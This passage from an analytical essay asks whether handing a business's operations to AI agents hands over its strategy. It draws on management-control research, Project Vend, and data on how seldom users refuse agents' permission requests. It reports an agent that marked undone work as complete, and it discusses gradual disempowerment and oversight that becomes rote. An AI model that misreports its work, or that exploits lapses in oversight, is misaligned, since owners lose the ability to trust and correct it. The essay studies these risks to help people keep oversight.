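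The metal cubes in Project Vend come closest to passing all three tests. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and Claudius turned the request into a line of "specialty metal items" and spent money on stock. Cubes remained on sale in the second phase, and Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine to engrave them in-house. The people running the project had committed equipment to a product line that a customer and an agent had started. The case is weaker on scope, because Anthropic had told Claudius that it could go beyond snacks and drinks, though Anthropic probably didn't have metal cubes in mind.

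The departures in the simulations were clearer, but they were mistakes. Opus 4.8's shop shrank and Kimi K2.6 gave up early, and both worked against the goal of ending the year with as much money as possible. Both patterns determined how the simulated shops were run for months, so in that sense they were de facto strategies, but no owner was there to notice or adopt them.

Simulated companies are also a poor place to look for new strategies. An agent at MiniCorp must choose from a fixed list of actions, so it can't propose that the company repair phones instead of selling chargers. Agents running the real shops could make that kind of proposal, but the shops had no stated strategy to compare it with. A better test would give an agent a real business, a written strategy narrow enough to depart from, and the freedom to do so.

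In most of Fan and colleagues' runs, the trading agent kept to one delivery speed, and half of the 18 models changed their prices fewer than three times a year on average. If such habits are general, an owner who states only a goal will probably get a strategy that the agent picks early and seldom reconsiders. The owner's instructions would then make the most difference in the first few weeks, before the agent settles on a strategy.

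## Boundary and interactive control of delegated operations

An owner who misses those first few weeks can still steer the agent later. Senior managers of large firms cannot make each branch's daily choices either, and Robert Simons of Harvard Business School studied how they cope. *Control in an Age of Empowerment* (Simons, 1995) summarized the framework of his book *Levers of Control* for managers, after several scandals in which employees with a lot of freedom had cost their firms large sums. At the investment bank Kidder, Peabody, for instance, a trader had allegedly booked fictitious profits, and the bank lost $350 million.

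Simons divides the ways managers control a firm into four "levers".

| Lever | What managers do | What it might look like in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | State what the organization values | "We sell things people are glad to receive" |
| Boundary | State what nobody may do | No food, and no contract longer than three months |
| Diagnostic | Compare results with a target and step in when they fall short | A profit of $2,000 a month |
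| Interactive | Regularly discuss changing information, in person, with the people below them | A monthly meeting about what is selling and why |

Most managers, Simons wrote, think of control only as measuring progress against a plan, which is the diagnostic lever.

### A list of projects to avoid

Simons thought managers who want enterprising employees should tell them what not to do rather than what to do, because detailed instructions discourage initiative, while a short list of prohibitions leaves people free to look for opportunities everywhere else.

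One of his examples is an international construction company with more than 25 offices, whose project managers make multimillion-dollar decisions far from headquarters. The company forbids work in certain countries where contractors have to pay bribes. It also keeps a "turkey list" of projects it has found unprofitable, such as sewage-disposal plants, and revises the list as managers learn what the company is good at.

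A construction company's list of prohibited projects may keep its project managers from bidding for a sewage plant, but it doesn't help them choose between a bridge and a hospital. If most of the managers happen to choose bridges, the company becomes a bridge builder without anyone breaking a rule. A boundary therefore rules out some emergent strategies and leaves the choice among the rest to whoever runs operations.

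Many choices can remain. Suppose the shop agent can choose from 20 lines of goods and has room for five, which allows 15,504 assortments. If the owner bans four of the lines, 4,368 assortments remain. The ban removes 72% of the possibilities, but the agent will still pick among the rest by its own rule, such as profit per foot of shelf.

Managers also have to think of a danger before they can forbid it. According to Simons, many firms write codes of conduct only after a scandal. General Electric adopted its rules on improper payments, price fixing and government contract billing after a crisis over each. Simons says a list of business opportunities to avoid helped the payroll company ADP achieve 133 consecutive quarters of double-digit growth in earnings per share, but he does not compare ADP with similar firms that had no such list.

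### A target that hides a change

Simons compares diagnostic controls to cockpit dials, which a pilot checks for anything abnormal. Davila, in *The Promise of Management Control Systems for Innovation and Strategic Change*, repeats a common comparison with a thermostat, which responds only when the temperature departs from the one somebody has set. Managers like such systems because they save attention. Simons (1994), in the chapter *Diagnostic Control Systems*, considered this saving the source of both their power and their danger.

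Suppose the owner sets a target of $2,000 profit a month. In January the shop earns $1,600 from gifts and $400 from phone accessories. Each month after that, gifts earn $200 less and accessories $210 more. By June, gifts earn $600 and accessories $1,450, or $2,050 in total. The owner's report shows the shop meeting its target every month and earning slightly more each time, while the gift business has mostly disappeared.

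Even an owner who avoids surrogation, and knows that profit is not the strategy, would find nothing in the report to ask about. A target for gift sales would have revealed the change, but the owner would have had to anticipate the change to set one, and the next change might be in opening hours or in the kind of customer.

Demanding targets can also lead managers to falsify reports. Simons followed ten newly appointed chief executives, many of whom set tough goals for their division managers within months. Several of these managers responded by making false accounting entries. One retailer suffered significant losses because it had based its stock and markdown decisions on the false figures.

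### Friday meetings at USA Today

An interactive control is a reporting system that senior managers regularly discuss in person with those below them to find and debate new strategic questions. At USA Today, senior managers received three reports every Friday covering the past week and the next few. They then met their key subordinates to work out what the figures meant, discussing how advertising sales compared with the plan, how much advertising customers had already booked for future issues, and what kinds of client were new.

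The managers looked for unexpected successes as well as shortfalls. Proposals from these meetings included a survey service for car advertisers, color advertisements smaller than a page, and having circulation salespeople sell advertising space in the regions. Circulation salespeople already knew the regions, so the last proposal was the kind of new combination of existing skills that Burgelman found in autonomous initiatives.

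The same figures can serve either purpose. Johnson & Johnson's managers re-estimated their profit plans during the year, asking what had changed since the last forecast, why, and what they would do about it. Most of the company's competitors approved an annual budget and then had staff report large deviations.

Interactive control mainly helps senior managers learn of an emergent strategy sooner. The retail chain's board heard about sandwiches only after two years of sales and sixty refitted shops. If it had discussed monthly with regional managers what was selling unexpectedly well, it might have heard about the first cabinets in Lisbon, when it could have stopped the idea cheaply or backed it on purpose. Once senior managers knowingly back a pattern, its later growth is deliberate.

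*Strategic Orientation and Top Management Attention to Control Systems* (Simons, 1991) is the field study behind this idea. It covered 30 businesses belonging to Johnson & Johnson and its competitors in health care products. Simons interviewed an average of five managers per company and asked subordinates to confirm which systems their superiors used. In 19 businesses, top managers used one system interactively and left the others to staff. In five, they used none interactively. The other six used all of their systems interactively, typically because of heavy losses, a merger or a new boss. They kept this up for only 8 to 12 months, and their employees reported great stress.

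The choice of system was often surprising. Managers of low-cost producers spent their meetings on new technology, because they already understood their costs and worried more about a competitor's invention. Managers of innovative firms spent theirs on profit plans, which showed how rivals' moves and new products were affecting the whole business. Both groups focused on whatever might upset their strategy. The study did not test whether the meetings led to better strategies.

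### Do firms with these controls do better?

Later researchers tried to test this, mostly with surveys. Bisbe and Otley (2004), in *The effects of the interactive use of management control systems*, found no general support for the idea that interactive control makes firms innovate more. It may do so in firms that innovate little, but it seemed to reduce innovation in highly innovative firms. The style of control did affect how much firms gained from their innovations. This fits the USA Today case fairly well, since senior managers in a meeting are probably better at picking out and funding good ideas than at producing them.

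Bedford (2015), in *Management control systems across different modes of innovation*, surveyed top managers of 400 firms from an Australian accounting body's database and grouped the firms by whether they mainly refined existing products, mainly looked for new ones, or did a lot of both.

| Kind of firm | Controls associated with better performance |
|---|---|
| Mainly refined existing products | Diagnostic and boundary, each separately |
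| Mainly looked for new products | Interactive |
| Did a lot of both | Diagnostic and interactive together, in balance |

*The Dynamics of Controlling Strategy*, another chapter of the book, argued that the levers are powerful because they complement each other. Bedford found this only in firms that did a lot of both, and only for one pair of levers. One manager per firm rated both the controls and the firm's performance at a single point in time, so the survey cannot show whether the controls improved performance or whether, for example, success gave managers more time for meetings.

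*Taking Stock of Research on the Levers of Control with Meta-Analytic Methods* (2023) pooled 58 samples with 10,374 observations. It found that organizations use the four levers together, and that the levers are related to performance through the capabilities they help build. Some of its results depend on how researchers define diagnostic control.

The most common criticism of Simons is that his concepts are poorly defined. Tessier and Otley (2012), in *A Conceptual Development of Simons' Levers of Control Framework*, argued that this vagueness had produced mixed results, because studies using the same word may measure different things. "Boundary", for example, covers both a ban on bribery and a ban on sewage plants. Tessier and Otley separate strategic boundaries from operational ones, and treat "diagnostic" and "interactive" as two ways of using a control. They also distinguish what managers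 intend a control to do from how employees perceive it.

The criticism weakens the survey evidence more than it weakens the practical advice. An owner can set a spending cap and hold a monthly meeting without deciding which category each belongs to. But the surveys are not a reliable basis for predicting how much either would improve a shop run by an agent.

### Boundaries for the shop agent

The obvious boundary, a spending cap on each order, does not limit total spending, and neither does the ban on goods under $15. Suppose the owner tells the agent to ask before placing any order over $500. The agent can still order $400 of phone accessories every week without asking, which comes to $20,800 a year, more than the owner's whole budget of $20,000. Adding a limit of $2,000 per supplier per quarter would make the agent ask in the sixth week.

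Banned lines of business work like the turkey list and have the same gap. Even the rule that no line may take more than 30% of the shelves depends on what counts as a line. An agent that records phone cases, chargers and headphones as separate lines could give each 30% and fill 90% of the shelves with electronics without breaking the rule. It could do this without trying to evade the rule, since a supplier's catalogue probably lists them separately too.

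A limit on the length of contracts may do more to preserve the owner's choices than either, because it keeps it easy for the owner to change their mind. In Project Vend, a required check on costs and delivery times seemed to help more than sales targets did, which also mildly supports rules about how an agent must proceed.

Some limits on an agent come from the company that trained it, and its owner cannot relax them. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, tested whether language models would change their recommendations in 20 business dilemmas when circumstances gave them a legitimate reason to. One comparison used the same Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a developer adjusts a model to favor values such as safety and honesty. After the training, the model changed its recommendations much less readily and ranked the interests of stakeholders, such as customers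 and employees, differently.

A developer's training can therefore influence which of the permitted options an agent chooses, something a list of prohibitions cannot do. Park's scenarios were hypothetical, and with commercial models he could only infer the developer's influence from how rigid the answers were. Still, an owner who writes five boundaries for an agent should assume that it already has other boundaries and some preferences.

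### How often people refuse an agent's requests

Instead of writing rules, the owner could approve every purchase. The best figures on how people use this power come from programming. Claude Code used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), they approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

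Approving 97% of permission requests isn't necessarily careless, because most commands are harmless. To test whether people refuse dangerous ones, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

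The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an owner would. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, which gave it a reason to emphasize how badly people did. The testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Even so, the refusal rate was so low that it could be off by a lot without changing the conclusion.

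Suppose the shop agent sends the owner ten purchase requests a day and one in a hundred is a bad mistake, or about three a month. An owner who catches 17% of them will stop about one every two months. At 5%, the owner will stop about one every seven months, after reading about 2,000 requests. Bad purchases may be easier or harder to spot than dangerous commands, but the number of requests will have much the same effect on the owner's patience.

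People also hand over more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between messages), compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

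In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to correct Claude or give it missing technical information (32%). Only 5% of interruptions were to change what the user wanted. When Claude stopped on its own, 35% of the time it was to offer a choice between approaches. So a good deal of the steering begins with the agent, which selects the options it offers.

People also seem to review agents' work less as tasks get more complicated. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks but 67% in the most complex. A Claude model made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers carried out later. All the figures come from one company's models, and mostly from programming.

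Approval has another weakness, which closer attention from the reviewer would not fix. An agent asks permission only for what it proposes to do, so nobody is asked to approve its decision to stop placing an order. The unguided agents at MiniCorp proposed so little advertising that a person reviewing every proposal would have had very little to approve or refuse.

### A monthly review

The gap between 3% and 39% suggests that people look harder at a plan than at a single step. People may often reject a plan just to ask for changes, so the 39% figure does not show that reviewers catch bad plans. But the gap is a reason for the owner to focus their limited attention on the agent's direction. A monthly review, modelled on Simons's interactive controls, could take an hour. The findings below are invented examples from the June review of the shop that was meeting its profit target.

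| Minutes | Question | Where the owner looks | What the owner finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | What takes more space or money than three months ago? | Till records and supplier invoices | Phone accessories went from 18% of the shelves to 27% |
| 15 | What has the agent stopped doing? | March's lists of products, suppliers and contacts | No orders to the local potter for ten weeks, and no emails to hotels since April |
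| 10 | What did customers ask for that the shop doesn't sell? | Emails and the weekend assistant | Eleven people wanted postcards |
| 10 | What sold better than expected? | The agent's forecasts and the till | Chargers, mainly to office workers |
| 10 | What will still commit the shop in three months? | Contracts and repeat orders | The agent proposes a year's contract for phone cases |
| 5 | What should change? | The answers above | The owner decides |

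The question about what the agent has stopped doing gets the most time because it is the hardest to answer from ordinary records. An agent's log records the orders it places but not the ones it no longer considers, so the owner needs an old list to compare it with. Here, the agent had dropped the hotels because its March emails brought in only a few sales. That was reasonable given March's figures, but hotels send guests to shops mostly in summer.

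As with staff who step outside an umbrella strategy, the owner could stop the growth of accessories, let it continue for another month, or decide that the shop is for office workers and rewrite the instructions to match. The owner refuses the year's contract, has the agent write to the hotels again until August, and puts off the larger decision. The owner can do this without reading the roughly 1,300 decisions the agent made in June, which would take nearly 22 hours at a minute each.

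How often the owner checks on the agent matters because changing course costs more over time, as it did in the example of mugs and scarves. If the owner had asked in the second month of mugs what the agent had stopped selling, they would at least have heard about scarves, and trying scarves for another month would have cost $10 in lost profit.

The review should not rely only on the agent for information. The MiniCorp agent marked undone work as complete, and a summary it wrote would have repeated the mistake. Bank statements, invoices and a conversation with the weekend assistant don't depend on the agent's account.

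Simons's meetings also worked partly because employees prepared for them. At PepsiCo, 60 or 70 employees began working on the new market-share figures every week because they knew senior managers would ask about them. An agent might not retain the owner's questions from one month to the next unless the owner adds them to its instructions. If the owner does, the agent can prepare the comparisons in advance, though it may then focus more on what the owner is likely to check.

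No published trial has compared agent-run businesses with and without such a review, and a monthly meeting could become as automatic as clicking "approve". The meeting also takes an hour per shop, which an owner of ten shops could manage. The retail chain, with sixty shops, would need 60 hours a month, so it would have to review a sample each month or appoint someone mainly to run the reviews.

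## Does delegating operations delegate strategy? The argument, premise by premise

The strong form of the thesis is that whoever runs operations makes the strategy, whatever goals the people in charge state. It cannot hold for every owner, because a monthly review would let the shop owner catch most changes of direction. Applied to AI, the strong form rests on five premises.

1. An organization's strategy is the pattern in what it does.
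2. Decisions made below the level where people state goals largely set that pattern.
3. A stated goal leaves many strategies open.
4. AI systems that run operations settle which of those strategies the organization follows.
5. The people at the top do not notice or correct the result in time.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, an AI system has a large influence over strategy by default. The argument needs premise 5 to show that this influence is a loss of control, because a default that people can see and change is an ordinary kind of delegation.

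### Authorship, control and endorsement

Premise 1 is Mintzberg's definition, and it makes the conclusion too easy to reach. If a strategy is only the pattern in a firm's actions, an agent that carries out those actions produces the strategy even if someone else chose every one of them. According to *Can AI Do Strategy?*, most definitions share the idea of a purposive process, in which decision makers select actions to bring about a future they want. By that standard, if a shop drifted into selling phone accessories without anyone intending it, the shop had no strategy for its owner to delegate.

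The accessories would still fill the shelves, though, so asking who authored the strategy, who controls it, and who endorses it is more useful than arguing about the word. The author is whoever made the choices that distinguish the strategy from others that would have met the same goal. Whoever can change the pattern, and knows enough to do so, controls it. People endorse the strategy when they look at the pattern and accept it as what the organization should be doing.

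| Pattern | Author | Control | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Honda turns down a department store chain | Kawashima | Fujisawa, who could have replaced Kawashima | Fujisawa probably would have agreed |
| Intel's factories drop memory chips | Nobody: planners applied a margin rule | Moore and Grove, once they saw it | Moore and Grove, afterwards |
| Outrage spreads on Facebook after April 2020 | Publishers and parties chasing a high score | Zuckerberg | Nobody, though Zuckerberg tolerated it |
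| The shop fills with phone accessories | The agent, or nobody | The owner, if the owner looks | Nobody so far |

A board of directors seldom writes its firm's strategy. It appoints a chief executive, hears the plan and approves it. The board has control and endorses the strategy without writing it, and hardly anyone sees this as a problem. An owner who reads an agent's plan and accepts it for good reasons is in much the same position. Showing that AI has become the author of a firm's strategy therefore isn't enough to establish the strong form, which also requires the owner to lose control.

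### Choices that other choices have to fit

The obvious objection to premise 2 is that leaders set the structural context by choosing the agent, its budget and its rules. Intel's case showed how much can depend on a rule. But small decisions can also constrain one another, and a formal theory of strategy helps explain how.

Eric van den Steen of Harvard defines strategy as "the smallest set of choices to optimally guide other choices". Gans (2025), in *AI as Strategist*, extends van den Steen's model to ask what would happen if an AI system did the strategist's job. In simplified form, a firm's revenue in the model is

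R = (sum of α for each decision that is right on its own) + (sum of γ for each pair of decisions that fit together)

Here α is what a firm gains by getting one decision right for its market, and γ is what it gains when two decisions suit each other.

Suppose the shop must choose its goods, hours and staff, and each pair of choices that fit together is worth $400 a month. Gifts fit with late hours and an experienced shopkeeper, while snacks fit with early hours and a student. Gifts are also worth $300 a month more than snacks on their own. A consistent gift shop therefore earns $1,500 a month, and a consistent snack shop earns $1,200.

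Now suppose the agent settles the hours first, and opens at seven because the courier comes at half past six. Gifts would still earn an extra $300 but clash with those hours, while snacks would earn an extra $400 because they fit. The agent picks snacks and then hires a student, so the courier's timetable has determined what kind of shop it is. Switching only the goods back to gifts would gain $300 but lose the $800 that comes from snacks fitting both the hours and the staff, so the owner would have to change all three decisions together.

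An owner who had said "gifts" at the start would have got the rest without mentioning hours or staff. This is good evidence against the strong form, because a person can steer many operational decisions by making one that the others depend on. Phone accessories are harder to steer because none of the 52 weekly increases guided the others, so the owner has to know which total to watch and set a limit on it.

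*Can AI Do Strategy?* offers another way to find where operations become strategy. It ranks the discretion that firms give AI by comparison with human jobs: analyst, associate, unit manager and chief executive. An AI in the unit manager's role makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, such as setting prices. These decisions become strategic when they determine how the firm competes or where its resources go at scale. Firms have good reason to delegate this kind of work early, because they can score the results quickly and limit the damage from mistakes. A firm could therefore give an AI a unit manager's discretion and find that its many decisions together give it a role closer to a chief executive's.

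### Telling a machine more than the goal

Premise 3 is plainly true of "make a profit", but an owner can give more detailed instructions than that. If running the shop involves ten choices with two options each, the goal alone permits 1,024 different shops, while a manual that settles seven of the choices leaves eight possible shops. An agent can consult a forty-page manual before every order, whereas a branch manager might skim it once.

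However, someone has to write the manual, and that person must know which choices matter before the shop opens. Writing a manual that covered everything would amount to running the shop in advance, which is the work the owner wanted to hand over. The owner may therefore want the agent to draft it. Park cites a distinction by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which tends to go to whoever has the information and takes the initiative. An owner who signs the agent's manual after a quick read has formal authority but perhaps little real authority.

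Park's experiments also suggest that some instructions may not work. Park gave the models 20 dilemmas, each with a cautious option and a commercial one. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either halt production to find the cause or keep producing. Park put each dilemma to the models 50 times in neutral wording, then 50 times under each of three pressures: shareholder demands, looming bankruptcy, and competition.

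| Model | Dilemmas where it favored the cautious option in neutral wording | How often pressure reversed that preference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 67% |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 9% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% |

Park measures how hard a preference is to reverse by how far the model's behavior would have to move before it chose both options equally often. If the model picks the cautious option with probability *p* in neutral wording, that distance is at least

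κ = ½ ln [1 / (4p(1 − p))]

The distance is 0.51 when *p* is 90%, 1.61 when it is 99% and 2.76 when it is 99.9%. A model that is 99% settled therefore needs about three times as large a push as one that is 90% settled. The owner can try different wording, but the developer's training largely determines how far wording can move the model.

Many owners would be glad to have an agent that resisted pressure to keep a contaminated plant running. The models were also only giving advice, and one that recommends halting production might still continue it if told to. Both commercial models were small and inexpensive. So the results show that owners can't assume every instruction will take effect, but not that instructions are useless. Premise 3 is well supported when owners only state goals, and much weaker when they also write down how they want to compete.

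### A faithful agent and its sixty copies

A middle manager may back a project because it will look good by the next promotion round. An AI agent has no such motive, so it may carry out its instructions more faithfully than the people in Bower's and Burgelman's studies did. This is a serious objection to premise 4, and it is probably often right for written instructions.

But premise 4 is about what the instructions leave out. An agent told only to make a profit must still decide whether to rank goods by profit per foot of shelf or per dollar of stock, and perfect obedience doesn't help it decide.

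Copies of one model may also fill the gaps in the same way everywhere. Suppose the retail chain's sixty branch managers each decide how much shelf space to give food. The sensible share is 25%, and each manager is typically ten percentage points too high or too low. These errors mostly cancel, so the chain's average is typically off by about 1.3 points (10 divided by the square root of 60). If one model with an error of the same size runs all sixty branches, the chain's average is off by ten points. Headquarters would also lose the chance to compare branches that made different choices.

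The same could happen across companies. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of companies' use of language models through programming interfaces, and warns that failures could therefore hit many firms together. Habits could spread the same way. Neshenko and Ryall (2026), in *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy*, describe firms whose AI strategists converge and earn high profits but rarely try new business models, even though many options remain. A person can break the pattern by introducing a new kind of business, but managers have a rational reason not to when profits are good.

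Uniformity isn't guaranteed, however, because the same model chose different delivery speeds in different runs of E-Commerce Bench. Chance differences would partly cancel out across sixty branches, as the managers' errors do.

Gans's model suggests that letting the agent only advise protects an owner less than it seems to. A strategist can guide other people's decisions through formal control or through influence. In a revised version, Gans finds that credibility substitutes for control, so the more people agree with the strategist, the less formal authority adds. If the owner nearly always accepts the agent's suggestions, the agent is setting the strategy. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) similarly predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous agents. If those teams are more efficient but their output reflects human values less well,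 important work could drift away from what people want even while people still take part in it.

In *AI as strategist*, a magazine version of the argument, Gans advises leaders to separate the decisions AI should make from those it should only inform. A retail chain, for instance, might let AI set daily prices and leave long-term brand positioning to people. The theory behind the advice gives a reason to worry about this division, because prices and brand interact strongly. Suppose a pricing agent finds each week that a 0.5% cut pays for itself. After a year prices are 23% lower, and the chain has become a discounter while the board still positions it as upmarket. Gans's paper also can't show that firms would divide the work well, because it is a thought experiment about a future AI, which it assumes to be stronger with data and weaker at ambiguous judgments.

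### Noticing in time

A branch manager may not remember why the shop stopped stocking pottery, but an owner can store every order and message an AI agent sends. In this respect, agents are easier to supervise than managers, which weakens premise 5. The records help only if someone checks them with the right question in mind, and they seldom list what the agent stopped considering.

Bohnsack and de Wet (2025), in *AI is the Strategy*, accept most of the argument but reject its conclusion. They describe "autonomous business models", in which AI agents run the way a firm creates, delivers and earns money from its product, while people set goals and limits. They call a system that tests a hundred price variations an hour "strategizing through execution". They write that humans become "the add-on", but insist in a footnote to the same sentence that people never cede control.

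Both statements can be true if control means only the right to step in. In their scheme, people mostly use that right when the AI flags an unfamiliar situation or when the goals change. Phone accessories that gain 1% of the shelves each week never create an unfamiliar situation. In their own diagram, the path to autonomy is labeled a reduction of strategic control.

The argument's two examples do not settle whether delegating operations also delegates strategy. Swan AI, a startup with three founders and more than twenty AI agents, aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone else. Its agents find sales leads for other companies, but the founders chose that business, and clients specify their target customers and goals before the agents start. The other example, a future version of the airline Ryanair, is imagined.

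In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about whole societies. They argue that economies and governments have served people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems could not run without human labor and cooperation. As AI replaces that labor, people lose much of their influence over these systems. Companies delegate hiring, investment and the choice of suppliers to AI because rivals that do so decide faster. This can happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system follows its instructions.

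Competition matters to premise 5 because it could put owners who keep checking at a disadvantage, but the size of that disadvantage depends on the kind of check. Suppose an owner's time is worth $60 an hour and the shop earns $2,000 a month. Reading all 1,300 of the agent's monthly decisions, at a minute each, would cost $1,300, while an hour-long monthly review would cost $60. A rival could easily drive out a shop that reads everything, but would struggle to drive out one that only holds the review. Kulveit and colleagues are therefore probably right that competition will reduce close oversight, but the argument is weaker for occasional, well-aimed oversight.

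They also propose measuring the problem, for example by tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much AI spends without supervision. The spending figure would be useful to a shop owner, but a count of major decisions would have missed the accessories.

Critics of gradual disempowerment raise several points that apply to firms too. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the most convincing versions of the story are those in which AI is misaligned (it pursues goals people don't want) or a few people end up with the power. Critics also argue that people will still own capital even if their labor becomes worthless, that handing decisions to well-aligned AI might be better than keeping them, and that a slow problem leaves time to respond.

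The point about ownership is strong for a firm, since the owner can close the shop whatever the agent has done. But someone can keep a formal right after losing the real power that came with it. Britain collects its taxes in the king's name, though he has no say in the rates. That example also supports the critics, because kings did not lose their power through gradual drift alone. Parliament fought one in a civil war and deposed another.

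Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the gradual scenarios contain only feedback that makes things worse and leave out the conflict and organized resistance that normally accompany new technology. The history of social media platforms partly supports this. Parents, journalists, juries and attorneys general pushed back, and Meta had to change its product for teenagers. But this took years, and by then the platforms had grown around their ranking programs, so premise 5 depends heavily on the phrase "in time".

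What counts as too late also matters. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that individually reasonable decisions to delegate can together weaken the institutions through which people challenge decisions and revise objectives. But it uses the term "disempowerment" only for a permanent loss, not for dependence or temporary delegation. A shop owner who has to pay $10,000 to get out of phone accessories has made an expensive mistake but still has control.

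### Changing the model and changing the goal

Two thought experiments separate the influence of the AI from that of the people who instruct it. In the first, the owner replaces the model that runs the shop. In the second, the owner changes the goal, say from "make a profit" to "serve the neighborhood". Everything else stays the same in each, and someone compares the shops a year later.

| | A new goal changes the shop | A new goal leaves the shop much the same |
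|---|---|---|
| **A new model changes the shop** | People and AI both shape the strategy, which is the weak form | The AI settles the strategy, which is the strong form |
| **A new model leaves the shop much the same** | People settle the strategy and the AI carries it out | Customers, contracts or something the models share settles it |

The owner would have to run each version several times. If the same model with the same goal gives 60% of the shelves to gifts in one run and 40% in another, a 20-point gap between two models is little evidence that the models differ.

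Researchers have already come close to testing what happens when the model changes and the goal stays the same. In E-Commerce Bench, models given the same goal and simulated market built very different companies, though some of the difference was due to skill. There is less evidence on changing the goal. When Zeng and colleagues changed only the guidance, advertising spending changed greatly, but that guidance was already a strategy. The result shows that agents respond when people state a strategy, but not how much they respond to a goal.

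Swapping models can hide their influence if their developers trained them toward similar values. Park reports that, with neutral wording, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the cautious option in all 20 dilemmas. Exchanging one for the other would have changed nothing, and an owner might have concluded that the situation had dictated the answer. But Llama without alignment training favored the cautious option in only half of the dilemmas, which suggests that training had a lot to do with the other two models' choices.

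The pressures in Park's experiment are a rough version of changing the goal. In dilemmas about the welfare of outsiders, they reversed GPT-5 mini's preference 78% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's 11%. Neither commercial model changed its preference in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. So the answer to the thought experiments probably varies with the decision as well as the model, and a firm could easily steer its AI on staffing but find it nearly impossible to do so on safety.

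### What is new compared with human managers

Owners have delegated operations to people for centuries, and the first three premises apply to a human branch manager as much as to an AI agent. Managers also bring values from elsewhere, such as their schooling and previous employers. But a chain that dislikes the results can change its managers' bonuses, retrain them or promote different people.

When the chain uses a commercial model, it delegates decisions to a system whose limits another company has set, which Park calls "stacked delegation". The chain can change the model's instructions or switch suppliers, but it can't change the training. When Park asked Llama to rank five groups with a stake in a company's decisions, the version without alignment training put shareholders first in 69% of cases and customers first in 8%. The version with alignment training put shareholders first in 28%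 and customers first in 42%. A board could inherit a change like that without discussing it. Firms that run and train their own models could avoid this problem, but Park's study does not cover them.

The supplier can also make the model swap by retiring one version and replacing it with another, and all sixty branches may then get a new operator overnight. A chain usually replaces human managers one at a time, while the others carry on as before.

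Human managers also provide a check that nobody designed. Kulveit and colleagues point out that states depend on officials and soldiers who can question or refuse orders. Similarly, a chain with sixty managers has sixty people who might complain that the branch no longer serves its regulars, or tell a customer, or resign. An AI agent might object too, but its developer will have influenced which objections it raises, and all sixty copies of the agent may overlook the same problem.

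Before signing a lease, an owner can test an AI agent in a simulated shop by running two models with the same goal, and one model with each of two goals. Employers can't hire the same human manager twice with different goals and compare the results. The test would be only as good as its simulated customers, but it would show the owner roughly how much of the strategy the stated goal would determine.
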